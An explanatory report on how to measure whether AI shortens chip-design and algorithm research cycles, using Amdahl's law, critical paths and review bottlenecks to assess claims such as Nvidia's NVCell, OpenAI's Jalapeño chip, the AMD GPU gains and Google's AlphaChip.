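# Is AI shortening research cycles in chip design and algorithm discovery? The evidence and how to measure it

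## Research cycles and what counts as shortening them

Chip engineers use AI to write descriptions of circuits, arrange components on silicon and look for errors. In research on algorithms, the step-by-step methods by which computers solve problems, AI systems propose a method, program it and test it, sometimes for hours without human intervention. AI models run on chips and learn using algorithms, so faster research in either field could bring forward the next generation of AI, which could in turn do more of the research.

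A research cycle is the time from starting a design or idea to having a tested result that the next round can build on. Claims about how much AI shortens it usually come as a multiple, such as ten or fifty times faster, which means little unless the reader knows when the timing started and stopped. Many of the multiples that companies publish cover a much shorter period than a full cycle.

### From specification to working silicon

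A chip begins as a specification, a document in ordinary language that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Architects then settle its main parts and how data moves between them. In the usual order described in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), engineers next model the chip's behaviour in a language such as C++ or MATLAB. They then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic and which software later turns into circuits. Next comes verification, in which engineers simulate the RTL and check that it meets the specification.

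Synthesis software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. In the next step, physical design, engineers place the gates on the silicon and route the wires. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools do most of the computing in both steps. Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). If the circuit misses its target clock rate, they change the RTL and must then repeat some of the verification. Tape-out is when the team sends the finished design for manufacture.

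*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) states that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million to develop, with a team of hundreds. The paper presents these figures as common knowledge, without a source, and comes from Verkor, a start-up whose product is an AI agent for chip design, so they are best treated as a rough guide. There is firmer evidence for one chip, Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which runs neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. It was in data centres by 2015, years before language models could write RTL.

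Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late.

Once a chip is designed, making the wafers takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021), published by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. Assembly, packaging and testing can add six more, for a total of up to 26 weeks. A wafer may go through 1,400 process steps. Before any of them can start, a mask shop has to make the photomasks, the templates through which light prints each layer of the circuit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before the industry had adopted the current generation of lithography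 machines, gives 7 to 13 days for one mask and 1 to 1.5 days in the factory for each layer. A wafer spends most of its time in the factory waiting for the next machine. If a plant holds 12,000 lots of wafers and starts 4,000 a month, a lot takes three months to get through, regardless of how quickly the chip was designed.

Design software cannot shorten these stages, though other software can help in limited ways. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, a perspective paper on AI in hardware design, Wang (2026) cites a 40- to 60-fold acceleration of some of the computing that goes into masks, and gains of 3 to 5 per cent in the throughput of factory equipment in selected applications. He warns against assuming that either gain cuts the time a wafer spends in the plant by the same amount. The first finished chips then need testing with real software at different voltages and temperatures, and reliability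 tests can involve running chips for long periods under heat and stress. Better software can choose and order these tests, but it cannot shorten the time a chip has to run in them.

Design tools can save a full manufacturing pass by catching errors before the chip is made. An error found in the first silicon may force a respin, a corrected version with new masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a later account of Verkor's agent, estimates that a mask set for the 2-nanometre N2 process costs more than $30 million, and by Yinug's figures a full new pass takes four to six months. Siemens EDA's post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) says that only 5 per cent of survey respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon in 2026, against 14.4 per cent in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical level in earlier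 surveys at around 30 per cent. Respondents reported these results to a company that sells verification tools, and a change in recruitment method in 2024 makes the comparison with the older figure less reliable. Even so, the design cycle for many projects probably includes more than one round of manufacturing.

A slower step can therefore shorten the cycle. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of a respin that adds six months, so the expected delay is three months. If an extra month of checking before tape-out halves the risk, the expected delay falls to a month and a half. On average, the project finishes two weeks sooner, even though it tapes out a month later.

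### From idea to adopted algorithm

An algorithm starts as an idea, such as a guess that a model would learn faster if its training code handled some step differently. Someone implements the idea as a working program and runs an experiment. Evaluation then shows whether the new method beats the old one and by how much. In the last stage, adoption, engineers build the method into the systems people use, and the next idea can start from there.

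This cycle varies too much in length for a single figure to mean much. At the short end, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of how it uses its Claude models in its own research, describes an exercise in speeding up a small model's training code. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. On a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, two researchers worked for about a week and closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the starting level and the best achievable one. Both tasks used small experiments with a scoring method fixed beforehand.

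Research cycles are much shorter when ideas can be tested quickly. For some problems, researchers can write an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate automatically, and rule out a bad idea in seconds or minutes. For others, the only convincing test is to train a large model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic improvement actually improved a model among the practical bottlenecks of AI research. A gain in a small trial may also disappear at full size. When Anthropic gave the supervision problem to AI agents, the agents did far better than the two researchers, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

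Large training runs thus slow algorithm research somewhat as manufacturing slows chip design. An AI system may write the code for an experiment in ten minutes, but the experiment takes just as long to run unless the code itself makes training faster. The comparison is not exact, because more computing power can shorten a run or allow several at once, whereas spending more money does little to speed up the thousand steps of making a wafer. Anthropic holds that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast.

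### What "faster" can mean

Four different quantities are called speed-ups or productivity gains, and a claim about one can be true even if the others barely change. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | How many times faster one piece of work goes with AI than without it | An engineer writes a test program in two days instead of eight: 4 |
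| Cycle speed-up | How many times shorter the whole research cycle becomes | A chip takes 19.5 months instead of 24: 1.23 |
| Progress speed-up | How many times faster the results of a field improve per calendar year because of AI | A field gains in eight months what would have taken it twelve: 1.5 |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI, after they have changed which tasks they do | A researcher's work over a year is worth half as much again: 1.5 |

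Task speed-up and value uplift differ because people change what they do when some of their work takes less time. Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of software errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic lists this among work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes did not save anyone four years. Value uplift measures what the fixes were worth, which may be much less than four years of an engineer's best work.

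Improving a result is also different from reaching it sooner. If an AI system makes a multiplier circuit 10 per cent smaller, the chip becomes cheaper to make or has room for more multipliers, but the project may take as long as before. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its matrix units are 10 per cent smaller than the human baseline. Only the first figure bears on the length of a cycle. The smaller units may still contribute to progress speed-up, because a field that gains more from each cycle improves faster per year even if its cycles don't get shorter.

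Teams can finish a design sooner by leaving features out. To get the first TPU out quickly, Google's engineers omitted hardware support for sparsity, which exploits the many zeros in a neural network's arithmetic, and kept it for future designs. Completion dates are therefore a poor measure of speed unless the designs being compared do the same job to the same standard.

All four definitions compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what the same people, with the same money and computing power, would have achieved without the AI system. Nobody can observe this directly, and using an industry average in its place can mislead, as the TPU shows. The TPU took 15 months, and subtracting 18 to 26 weeks for manufacture, based on Yinug's later figures, leaves about nine to eleven months for design and verification. A company that gets from first design to tape-out in nine months today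 has easily beaten the 18-to-36-month rule of thumb, but has roughly matched what a high-priority team managed over a decade ago without generative AI. A short schedule alone therefore cannot establish an AI effect. The TPU was a comparatively simple chip, with control logic on only 2 per cent of its area, so AI may still have contributed to a more complex chip designed in the same time.

One way to estimate the counterfactual is to survey people about it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with having no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes extra projects like the 800 fixes, but respondents still had to guess how much they would produce without AI, which is no longer how they work.

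### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can help. The same reasoning applies to any job that gets only partly faster, including a research cycle in which some tasks speed up and others don't.

Let a project take time T, and let AI make a share p of that time s times faster. The untouched work still takes (1 − p)T. The accelerated work now takes pT/s. The speed-up S of the whole project is the old time divided by the new:

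S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p), which depends only on the share of the work that AI does not speed up.

If AI makes six months of work in a hypothetical 24-month chip programme four times faster, those six months become 1.5. The other 18 months don't change, so the programme takes 19.5 months. With p = 0.25 and s = 4, the formula gives a cycle speed-up of 1/(0.75 + 0.0625), or 1.23. Even if AI did the six months' work instantly, the programme would still take 18 months, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.33. A speed-up of 1.23 shortens the programme by 19 per cent, not 23, and many claims overstate the time saved by confusing the two figures.

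The table shows the same programme with different amounts of work under AI's influence.

| Work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 months | 19.5 months (1.23) | 18.6 months (1.29) | 18 months (1.33) |
| 12 of 24 months | 15 months (1.60) | 13.2 months (1.82) | 12 months (2.00) |
| 18 of 24 months | 10.5 months (2.29) | 7.8 months (3.08) | 6 months (4.00) |

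Speeding up more of the work matters more than speeding up a small part of it by a large factor. Doubling the speed of twelve months of work shortens the programme to 18 months, the same as eliminating six months of work entirely. The bottom row is close to the largest reduction that design software could achieve for a chip on this schedule, because manufacturing takes about six months at the upper end of Yinug's range.

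Wang uses different numbers from the 24-month example but gets nearly the same answer: if writing RTL takes 20 per cent of a project and becomes 20 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1.235. He also extends the calculation to several stages with different speed-ups. In one scenario, he assumes that specification and RTL writing become four times faster, verification twice as fast and fabrication 3 per cent faster, with smaller gains elsewhere and some added overhead. A chip project that runs through to a qualified device then speeds up by a factor of 1.47, and a reusable design block, which is never fabricated on its own, by a factor of 1.83. Wang says he made up these inputs. The two results differ because the cycles end at different points and divide their time differently among the stages.

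Economic models of AI research distinguish the same two quantities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as how much of a task AI completes per unit of computing power. These correspond roughly to p and s. The model treats tasks as complements, meaning that doing more of one task only poorly makes up for doing too little of another. The tasks that AI cannot do therefore limit the benefit of efficiency gains, much as in Amdahl's formula.

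The value of p can rise as tools improve. A tool that writes only RTL today may also write the tests and interpret the failures next year. Krishna and his co-authors argue that a design agent must cover everything from the concept to the finished layout to avoid the limit set by Amdahl's law. Wang also accepts that better models may speed up major parts of verification. The law allows for larger gains, but we can't calculate a cycle speed-up from a task speed-up without knowing what share of the cycle the task occupies.

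A different objection is that people may use the time they save to do more work rather than finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, and contrasts it with John Gustafson's later argument that users of parallel computers, given more processors, may solve bigger problems in the same time instead of the same problem in less. A design team might likewise keep its 24-month cycle but explore ten architectures instead of two. Its cycle speed-up would be 1, meaning no change, even though the chip might be much better.

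### Work that runs side by side

The formula describes a project in which each job starts when the previous one ends. In practice, teams work in parallel, so the end date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of jobs that must be done one after another. The 19.5-month result holds only if all six months of accelerated work are on that path.

Suppose that physical design takes six months and runs alongside eight months of verification, and that tape-out has to wait for both. Making physical design four times faster cuts it to a month and a half but doesn't change the tape-out date. Making verification four times faster instead cuts it to two months, but tape-out comes only two months earlier because it still has to wait for physical design. Speeding up one task can shift the critical path to another, so the time savings that two tools achieve separately do not simply add up.

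AI can also shorten the schedule without reducing the total amount of work, for example by letting a team begin verifying early parts of a design while it is still writing the rest. To find out which of these happened in a real project, researchers need to know when each task began and ended and what it waited for. Adding up the tools' running times will not show this, as Wang points out.

Faster drafting can lengthen the steps that AI does not speed up. If five engineers each need half a day to check a proposed design change, together they can check ten a day, so they keep up with eight proposals a day. If an AI system raises the number to twenty, the backlog grows by ten every day, and a good change may wait for weeks behind bad ones. A quick automatic filter that lets through only eight of the twenty would stop the backlog from growing, provided it does not discard the best proposals.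 Backlogs can also form for simulation servers and software licences. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Individual drafts can also take longer to check. An assistant that misreads the specification may write a circuit and tests that share the mistake, so the circuit passes. In Wang's example, an AI system changes a buffer between two parts of a chip to remove a timing problem, but the new version accepts data it has no room to keep whenever the receiving side stalls. A short test in which the receiver never stalls will miss the fault. A small edit can also invalidate earlier checks. Changing one line on a control signal that reaches much of the chip may alter the timing in many places, and engineers then have to repeat the physical analysis.

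In the 24-month programme, two extra months of checking would lengthen the cycle from 19.5 months to 21.5 and reduce the cycle speed-up from 1.23 to 1.12. Four and a half extra months would eliminate the speed-up, even though drafting would still be four times faster.

Wang proposes measuring time to accepted change, which includes these side effects. It runs from when engineers have both a change request and the criteria for accepting it until the change meets those criteria, which the AI system cannot alter. Attempts that are never accepted also count, because an average over successes alone could make a tool that fails on every hard change look fast.

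## What chip makers report about AI in their design work

Chip companies used machine learning in design before language models could write usable RTL, and their published claims range from one repetitive task to an entire chip. Most of these claims come from firms that sell the tools, chips or AI models involved, and outsiders can rarely check the comparisons behind them. But because almost nobody outside these firms sees commercial projects, the claims are still the best source on what happens in them.

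### Searching the settings of EDA tools

In *A General Framework For VLSI Tool Parameter Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Agnesina, Pentapati and Lim report that modern tools for turning RTL into a physical layout have more than 10,000 settings, and they argue that only experts can tune them well. An engineer working by hand picks a combination, waits for the tools to finish, checks the resulting power, performance and area (PPA), and then tries another.

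Synopsys, one of the largest makers of EDA tools, sells DSO.ai, a program that automates this search. It uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns by trial and error from a score. According to slides from Synopsys (2021), the program chooses settings, the ordinary EDA tools run with them, and the resulting timing, power and area determine the score that guides the next choice. The search produces a Pareto front, a set of designs in which none can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Synopsys' *Accelerating EDA with AI for Improved SoC* says the program also reads the data the tools generate along the way and adjusts its choices as the design develops.

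The slides compare more than 100 engineer-months of manual exploration with a few days of automatic search. These figures don't give a speed-up because the first measures labour and the second measures elapsed time. Twenty engineers could do 100 engineer-months of work in five months, and a team with a deadline would probably stop much sooner and accept a slightly worse chip.

Synopsys (2023) reported that customers had taped out 100 commercial designs with DSO.ai by February 2023. STMicroelectronics reported that it explored power, performance and area options more than three times as productively while implementing a new Arm processor core. The announcement does not give the length of any project, with or without the tool, so the threefold gain is at most a task speed-up for one part of physical design.

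SK hynix, a memory maker, reported that DSO.ai cut cell area by 15 per cent in one project and shrank the die, the finished piece of silicon, by 5 per cent. A percentage saving in one part of a chip is smaller as a share of the whole chip, and this also applies to the circuit savings OpenAI reports, described below.

The search may also have to start largely from scratch for each design. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues argue in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Efficient Physical Design Parameter Tuning* that DSO.ai and similar optimisers treat the design process as a black box, which makes it hard to apply what they learn from one circuit to another.

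### Laying out standard cells

Synthesis builds a chip from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. When a company moves to a new manufacturing process, the permitted shapes and spacings change, and engineers have to redraw the whole library of cells. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said at the company's GTC conference in 2026 that redrawing a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight people about ten months. In remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*, he said that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and that its cells match or beat the human designs in size, power and delay.

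*NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) describes the original version of the program. A cell has two rows of transistors, one for each electrical type. The program first chooses how to pair and order the transistors, aiming for a narrow cell that still leaves room for the wires. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and tends to keep those that improve its score. The researchers also trained a faster placement program by reinforcement learning, and it matched the cell width achieved by annealing on 84 per cent of the cells they tested.

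Next, a genetic algorithm produces many candidate wirings and combines parts of the better ones. Some candidates still break the manufacturing rules, for instance by running two wires too close together. A second reinforcement-learning program repairs them by adding short pieces of metal to the lowest wiring layer. It receives a small penalty for each addition and a large reward when the number of violations falls. A separate checker counts the violations, so nobody has to translate the rules into equations. Nvidia's researchers trained the repair program on a single flip-flop, yet it worked on every other cell they tried, because violations are local patterns that recur across cells.

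This version produced error-free layouts for over 92 per cent of more than 1,000 cells. Of those layouts, 15 per cent were narrower than the versions in the existing library and fewer than 2 per cent were wider. Most took seconds or minutes, and the largest took a couple of hours. The program could not handle cells that span several rows.

Nvidia's earlier accounts of the saving mention the cells that NVCell could not do. *Silicon Express Lanes*, Merritt's 2021 post on Nvidia's blog, reports that months of work for a ten-person team became a couple of days of computing, after which engineers designed a few difficult cells by hand. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, the cells left for engineers are 8 per cent of the library. Going from ten months to one night is a speed-up of about 300 times. If people still have to draw 8 per cent of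 the cells, and each takes as long as an average cell, the same eight-person team needs another three and a half weeks and the speed-up drops to about 12 times. Difficult cells probably take longer than average, which would reduce it further.

Dally's 2026 description does not mention any remaining cells, so later versions may handle them all, though *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reported that leading automatic tools still struggled with complex cells that store data. Dally's comparison also omits the time Nvidia spent developing NVCell, although the company can reuse the tool for every later library.

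How much sooner a GPU is finished depends on whether other work was waiting for the cell library. Architects can plan the chip and engineers can write RTL while another team draws the cells, so the project could save far less than ten months. Dally described design verification as the "long pole" before tape-out. Nvidia still has to emulate its designs and run experiments on them to make sure they work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

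### Rewriting RTL

Language-model agents work earlier in the process, on the RTL. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) explains that two pieces of RTL can describe the same behaviour but have different PPA after synthesis. For example, a × c + b × c equals (a + b) × c, but the first describes two multipliers and an adder, while the second describes only one of each. Synthesis software finds some of these savings but misses others.

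The agents in *Alpha-RTL* (2026) and *RTLScout* (2026) start with RTL that already works. In *Alpha-RTL*, the prompt contains the code, its specification, and its area, delay and power from synthesis. The model has to write a new version that lowers the product of these three values. After each attempt, it receives its previous code with the new measurements and tries again. The agent in *RTLScout* runs the synthesis and timing tools itself and can also mark parts of the circuit for a separate optimiser.

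Every rewrite of a design must be checked for changes in behaviour. *POET* (Ping, Li and Zhang, 2026) simulates the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and compares the rewrite's outputs with the original's. Simulation can miss a rare fault, because a circuit with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs. Formal equivalence checking is stricter because it either proves that two designs agree on all inputs or produces a counterexample. *FormalRTL* (2026) passes these counterexamples back to the model to guide its repairs.

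An exact reference makes this work well suited to AI, because if a model misreads the specification, tests it wrote itself cannot mask the mistake. However, an equivalence check cannot reveal an error that was already in the original.

The gains can be large on small research designs. The system in *POET* achieved the lowest power on all 40 circuits in its benchmark. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), agents rewrote five designs so that idle parts stop receiving the clock signal. This cut power by an average of 23.6 per cent on selected workloads, compared with 4.1 per cent for a commercial tool. The system in *FormalRTL* writes new RTL instead of improving existing code, and its designs were usually larger and slower than manual ones, though it aimed at correctness first. None of these results measures how long an engineer would have needed.

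Cognichip, a start-up, says that one engineer using its AI system took ten days to produce and verify RTL that would normally occupy a full team for about 20 weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* points out that the unnamed customer had already written a 55-page specification and that Cognichip has not disclosed how complex the design was. The system also does not place or route circuits, and a design estimated to meet its targets may miss them after those steps. Taken at face value, the claim implies a task speed-up of 14. That would save a little over four months in the 24-month programme used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, for a cycle speed-up of 1.22.

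Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, gives a more modest example in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Turning an informal description of a chip's power wiring into a formal one now takes a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, although someone still has to check the output.

### AMD's "year of progress"

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model had improved the power, performance and area (PPA) of AMD's flagship GPU design by up to 14 per cent, starting from heavily optimised circuits. The model rewrote the register-transfer level (RTL) code and used Synopsys tools to check that each block still behaved the same and to estimate its PPA. AMD also verified single-digit gains in blocks of its next flagship CPU. It has included some of the GPU changes in a design already sent for manufacture and added others to its files for future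 products. A faulty change could force AMD to make a new set of masks and delay the chip by months, so its decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence of their quality than a benchmark score.

OpenAI describes the result as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. If that means a year at AMD's usual pace, the speed-up is at least 12/5, or 2.4. But OpenAI did not publish that pace. If AMD's engineers normally improve these circuits by 14 per cent a year, the description is accurate. At 7 per cent a year, the model would have delivered two years of progress, and at 28 per cent, only six months. That pace would have to cover RTL improvements alone, because each new GPU also benefits from better manufacturing and new architecture, which this work did not change.

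The 14 per cent figure is ambiguous because PPA is three quantities and OpenAI does not explain how it combined them. If it multiplied them, as *Alpha-RTL* does, cutting area, delay and power by 5 per cent each would be enough, since 1 − 0.95³ is 0.143. Cutting power alone by 14 per cent would give nearly the same score. The figure is also a maximum ("up to"), so other results were lower.

Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* quotes a slightly different description from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "roughly an additional year of progress". If that year came on top of what AMD's engineers would have achieved in those five months anyway, the total is 17 months of progress in five, a speed-up of 3.4 instead of 2.4. Neither version shows that the pace can last. A first pass over existing code may find the easiest improvements, although OpenAI expects to find more.

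OpenAI's account also omits how many engineers took part and how much computing power the model used, so readers cannot tell what AMD could have achieved by spending the same money on more engineers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* adds that it is unclear whether the work used unmodified models.

The companies have reasons to present the result favourably. A deal announced by OpenAI (2025) lets it acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, partly on condition that AMD's share price reaches certain targets. OpenAI is also developing a chip-design model with Synopsys, and the two will share the revenue, according to ETN's *GPT-Synopsys ryhtyy piirisuunnittelijaksi*. These interests don't make the engineering claims false, but outsiders are least able to check the claim of "a year".

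### Jalapeño's smaller circuits

OpenAI has published more about Jalapeño, its first chip, which it designed with Broadcom to run trained AI models. Its engineers began using the o3-mini model on the design in early 2025. One multiplier that the models redesigned took up about 15 per cent less cell area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15 per cent but still took two cycles.

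The team estimates that changes proposed by models cut standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and 10 per cent in the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in a neural network. In August, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, had reported 8 per cent for the vector unit and the same 10 per cent for the matrix unit. The 13 per cent figure refers to standard-cell area and the 8 per cent figure only to "area", which may explain the difference. OpenAI says the changes worked in the manufactured chip, so the evidence that they function no longer comes only from simulation. The area savings are still the team's own estimate, and OpenAI has not said what share of the chip the two units occupy.

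Brockman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's models had found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. Without the models, though, the team might well have sent a somewhat larger or slower chip to the factory on the same day. Brockman described giving the models components that people had already optimised, so the team had working versions to fall back on. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI's work on the arithmetic circuits with fitting more computing performance into the chip "on schedule".

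### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance custom chip. Shan and his co-authors date the tape-out to November 2025, so the nine months began around February 2025. They say the whole effort took about 16 months, starting in mid-2024 with the first hiring and design work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, places the architecture concept in late 2024 and counts the nine months from initial RTL.

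Other reporting supports an earlier start. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024), by October 2024 OpenAI had been planning a chip for around a year, had about 20 people on the team and had worked with Broadcom for months, though discussions were still at an early stage. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* (2025) reported in February 2025, as the nine months were beginning, that the company would finalise the design within a few months. Tape-out came later than that, so either the sources were optimistic or the team reworked the design heavily.

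The table divides two possible baselines by Jalapeño's time to tape-out. The first is Verkor's unsourced rule of thumb of 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip. The second is the estimated nine to eleven months that the first TPU took, excluding manufacture.

| Start of the count | Months to tape-out | Speed-up over an 18-to-36-month project | Speed-up over the first TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | 16 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
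| Architecture concept, late 2024 | About 12 | 1.5 to 3.0 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Initial RTL, early 2025 | 9 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

Depending on the row and column of the table, Jalapeño was developed four times as fast as a normal project or took well over a year to reach a point that Google's engineers had reached in less than one. Neither comparison is fair. Jalapeño's development time is counted only up to tape-out, so if the rule of thumb includes manufacture, the third column makes the project look faster than it was. The fourth column compares Jalapeño with a much simpler chip as if the two were equivalent. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, has a separate piece of silicon for communication, and can work in a network of 2,048 chips.

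A research cycle ends with a tested result, which Jalapeño did not have at tape-out. OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory by June 2026, about 16 months after the nine-month count began and about 23 months after the first hiring. OpenAI plans to begin deployment only at the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect output to increase gradually over 2027, although a summary line in the June announcement describes the nine months as going from design "to production". By August 2026, a revised version with about 25 per cent better performance per watt was already in the factory.

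Jalapeño's performance matters too, because a quickly designed chip speeds up progress only if it improves on what was already available. OpenAI compared it with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 systems and measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput. Shan and his co-authors consider that comparison somewhat unfair because Nvidia's newer Rubin chip taped out a month before Jalapeño, also uses HBM4, and was starting to reach customers in August 2026. In the published results, Jalapeño produced more text per unit of power than Rubin but cost about the same for a given amount of text. OpenAI supplied its chip's figures, and the analysts watched the tests but did not run their full set. The Rubin results included speculative decoding, a technique that lowers the cost of generating text. Jalapeño ran without it, so its cost could fall further.

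### Who gets the credit for the schedule

In June, OpenAI attributed Jalapeño's speed to close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon, and the use of its own models for parts of the design. It did not say how much each contributed. In its August post, OpenAI went further, describing AI as "enabling" the nine-month schedule by exploring implementations and shortening the rounds of design, measurement and verification. Neither post gives the length of a round before and after OpenAI began using the models.

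Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, as saying that his team starts hundreds of agents overnight to run verification, fix timing problems and reduce area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong and adjust the tools' settings. Verification and timing are often on the critical path, so getting through a round of failures by morning could bring tape-out forward, which a smaller multiplier would not do.

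The short schedule has other plausible explanations. Ho and another senior engineer, Thomas Norrie, had built TPUs at Google. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, so a team new to making chips did not have to learn everything itself. The engineers used a hardware description language called XLS alongside an internal AI model, and they made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Shan and his co-authors regard the schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very capable team.

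The project also appears to have moved quickly before AI could have contributed much. *OpenAI plans to cut Nvidia dependency with own AI chip* (2025), a February 2025 Reuters report carried by Business Day, describes fast progress on a process that can take other companies years longer. OpenAI says it used o3-mini on the design in early 2025, so much of that progress probably came from existing staff and partners. The models may still have saved a great deal of time in the following months, when most of the detailed design and checking took place.

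No one ran the same project without AI, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long it would have taken. Without the models, the nine-month design phase could have taken ten months, or eighteen. With about seven months for manufacture and early testing in either case, the cycle up to working samples would have taken about 17 or 25 months instead of 16, a speed-up of about 1.06 or 1.56 times.

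## The dispute over Google's AlphaChip

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the Jalapeño project without AI, but outsiders have rerun parts of the work behind an older claim from Google. No result in AI chip design has had closer scrutiny. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that an AI system could lay out parts of a chip in under six hours. They wrote that the same job took engineers "months of intense effort" and that the system's layouts matched or beat the human ones. Google later named the system AlphaChip. Richard Ho, now at OpenAI, was a co-author.

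### How AlphaChip places a chip's largest parts

A macro is a large ready-made component, often a memory array. One section of a modern chip can hold hundreds of macros among millions of small standard cells. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that none overlap and the standard cells and wires still fit around them. Poor positions lengthen the wires, which wastes power and delays signals. No known algorithm can guarantee the best arrangement of a large circuit in a practical amount of time.

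Google's researchers had described their approach a year earlier in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The software first divides the chip area into a grid and sorts the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, according to a summary by NTU EDA Lab. A graph neural network, which works on items and the links between them, then turns the circuit into lists of numbers describing each component and its connections. A second part of the system uses these numbers to pick a grid square for each macro in turn. A simpler program, which treats connections as springs, spreads the clusters around the macros.

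Only then does the system receive a reward, which it uses to adjust its future choices:

R = −(W + αD + βC)

W is the estimated wire length. D is the density, which is high where components crowd together, and C is the congestion, which is high where too many wires need the same space. The weights α and β set how much density and congestion count. The sum in brackets is called the proxy cost because it stands in for measurements that would take hours of further processing.

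To estimate the length of one connection, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. W comes from adding up these estimates across the circuit. The formula does not measure timing, meaning whether signals arrive early enough for the chip to run at its intended clock rate.

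AlphaChip can train on other circuits before it starts on a new one. Google calls this pre-training and considers it the method's main advantage, because the system should get faster and better with each circuit.

### Six hours compared with what?

Google's estimates of the human effort range from days to months. The *Nature* paper's summary gives months, Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives several weeks, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* gives "weeks or months". Chip-design researcher Igor Markov notes in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) that the *Nature* paper also gives "days or weeks". Compared with six hours, three days gives a task speed-up of 12, three weeks gives 84 and three months gives about 365.

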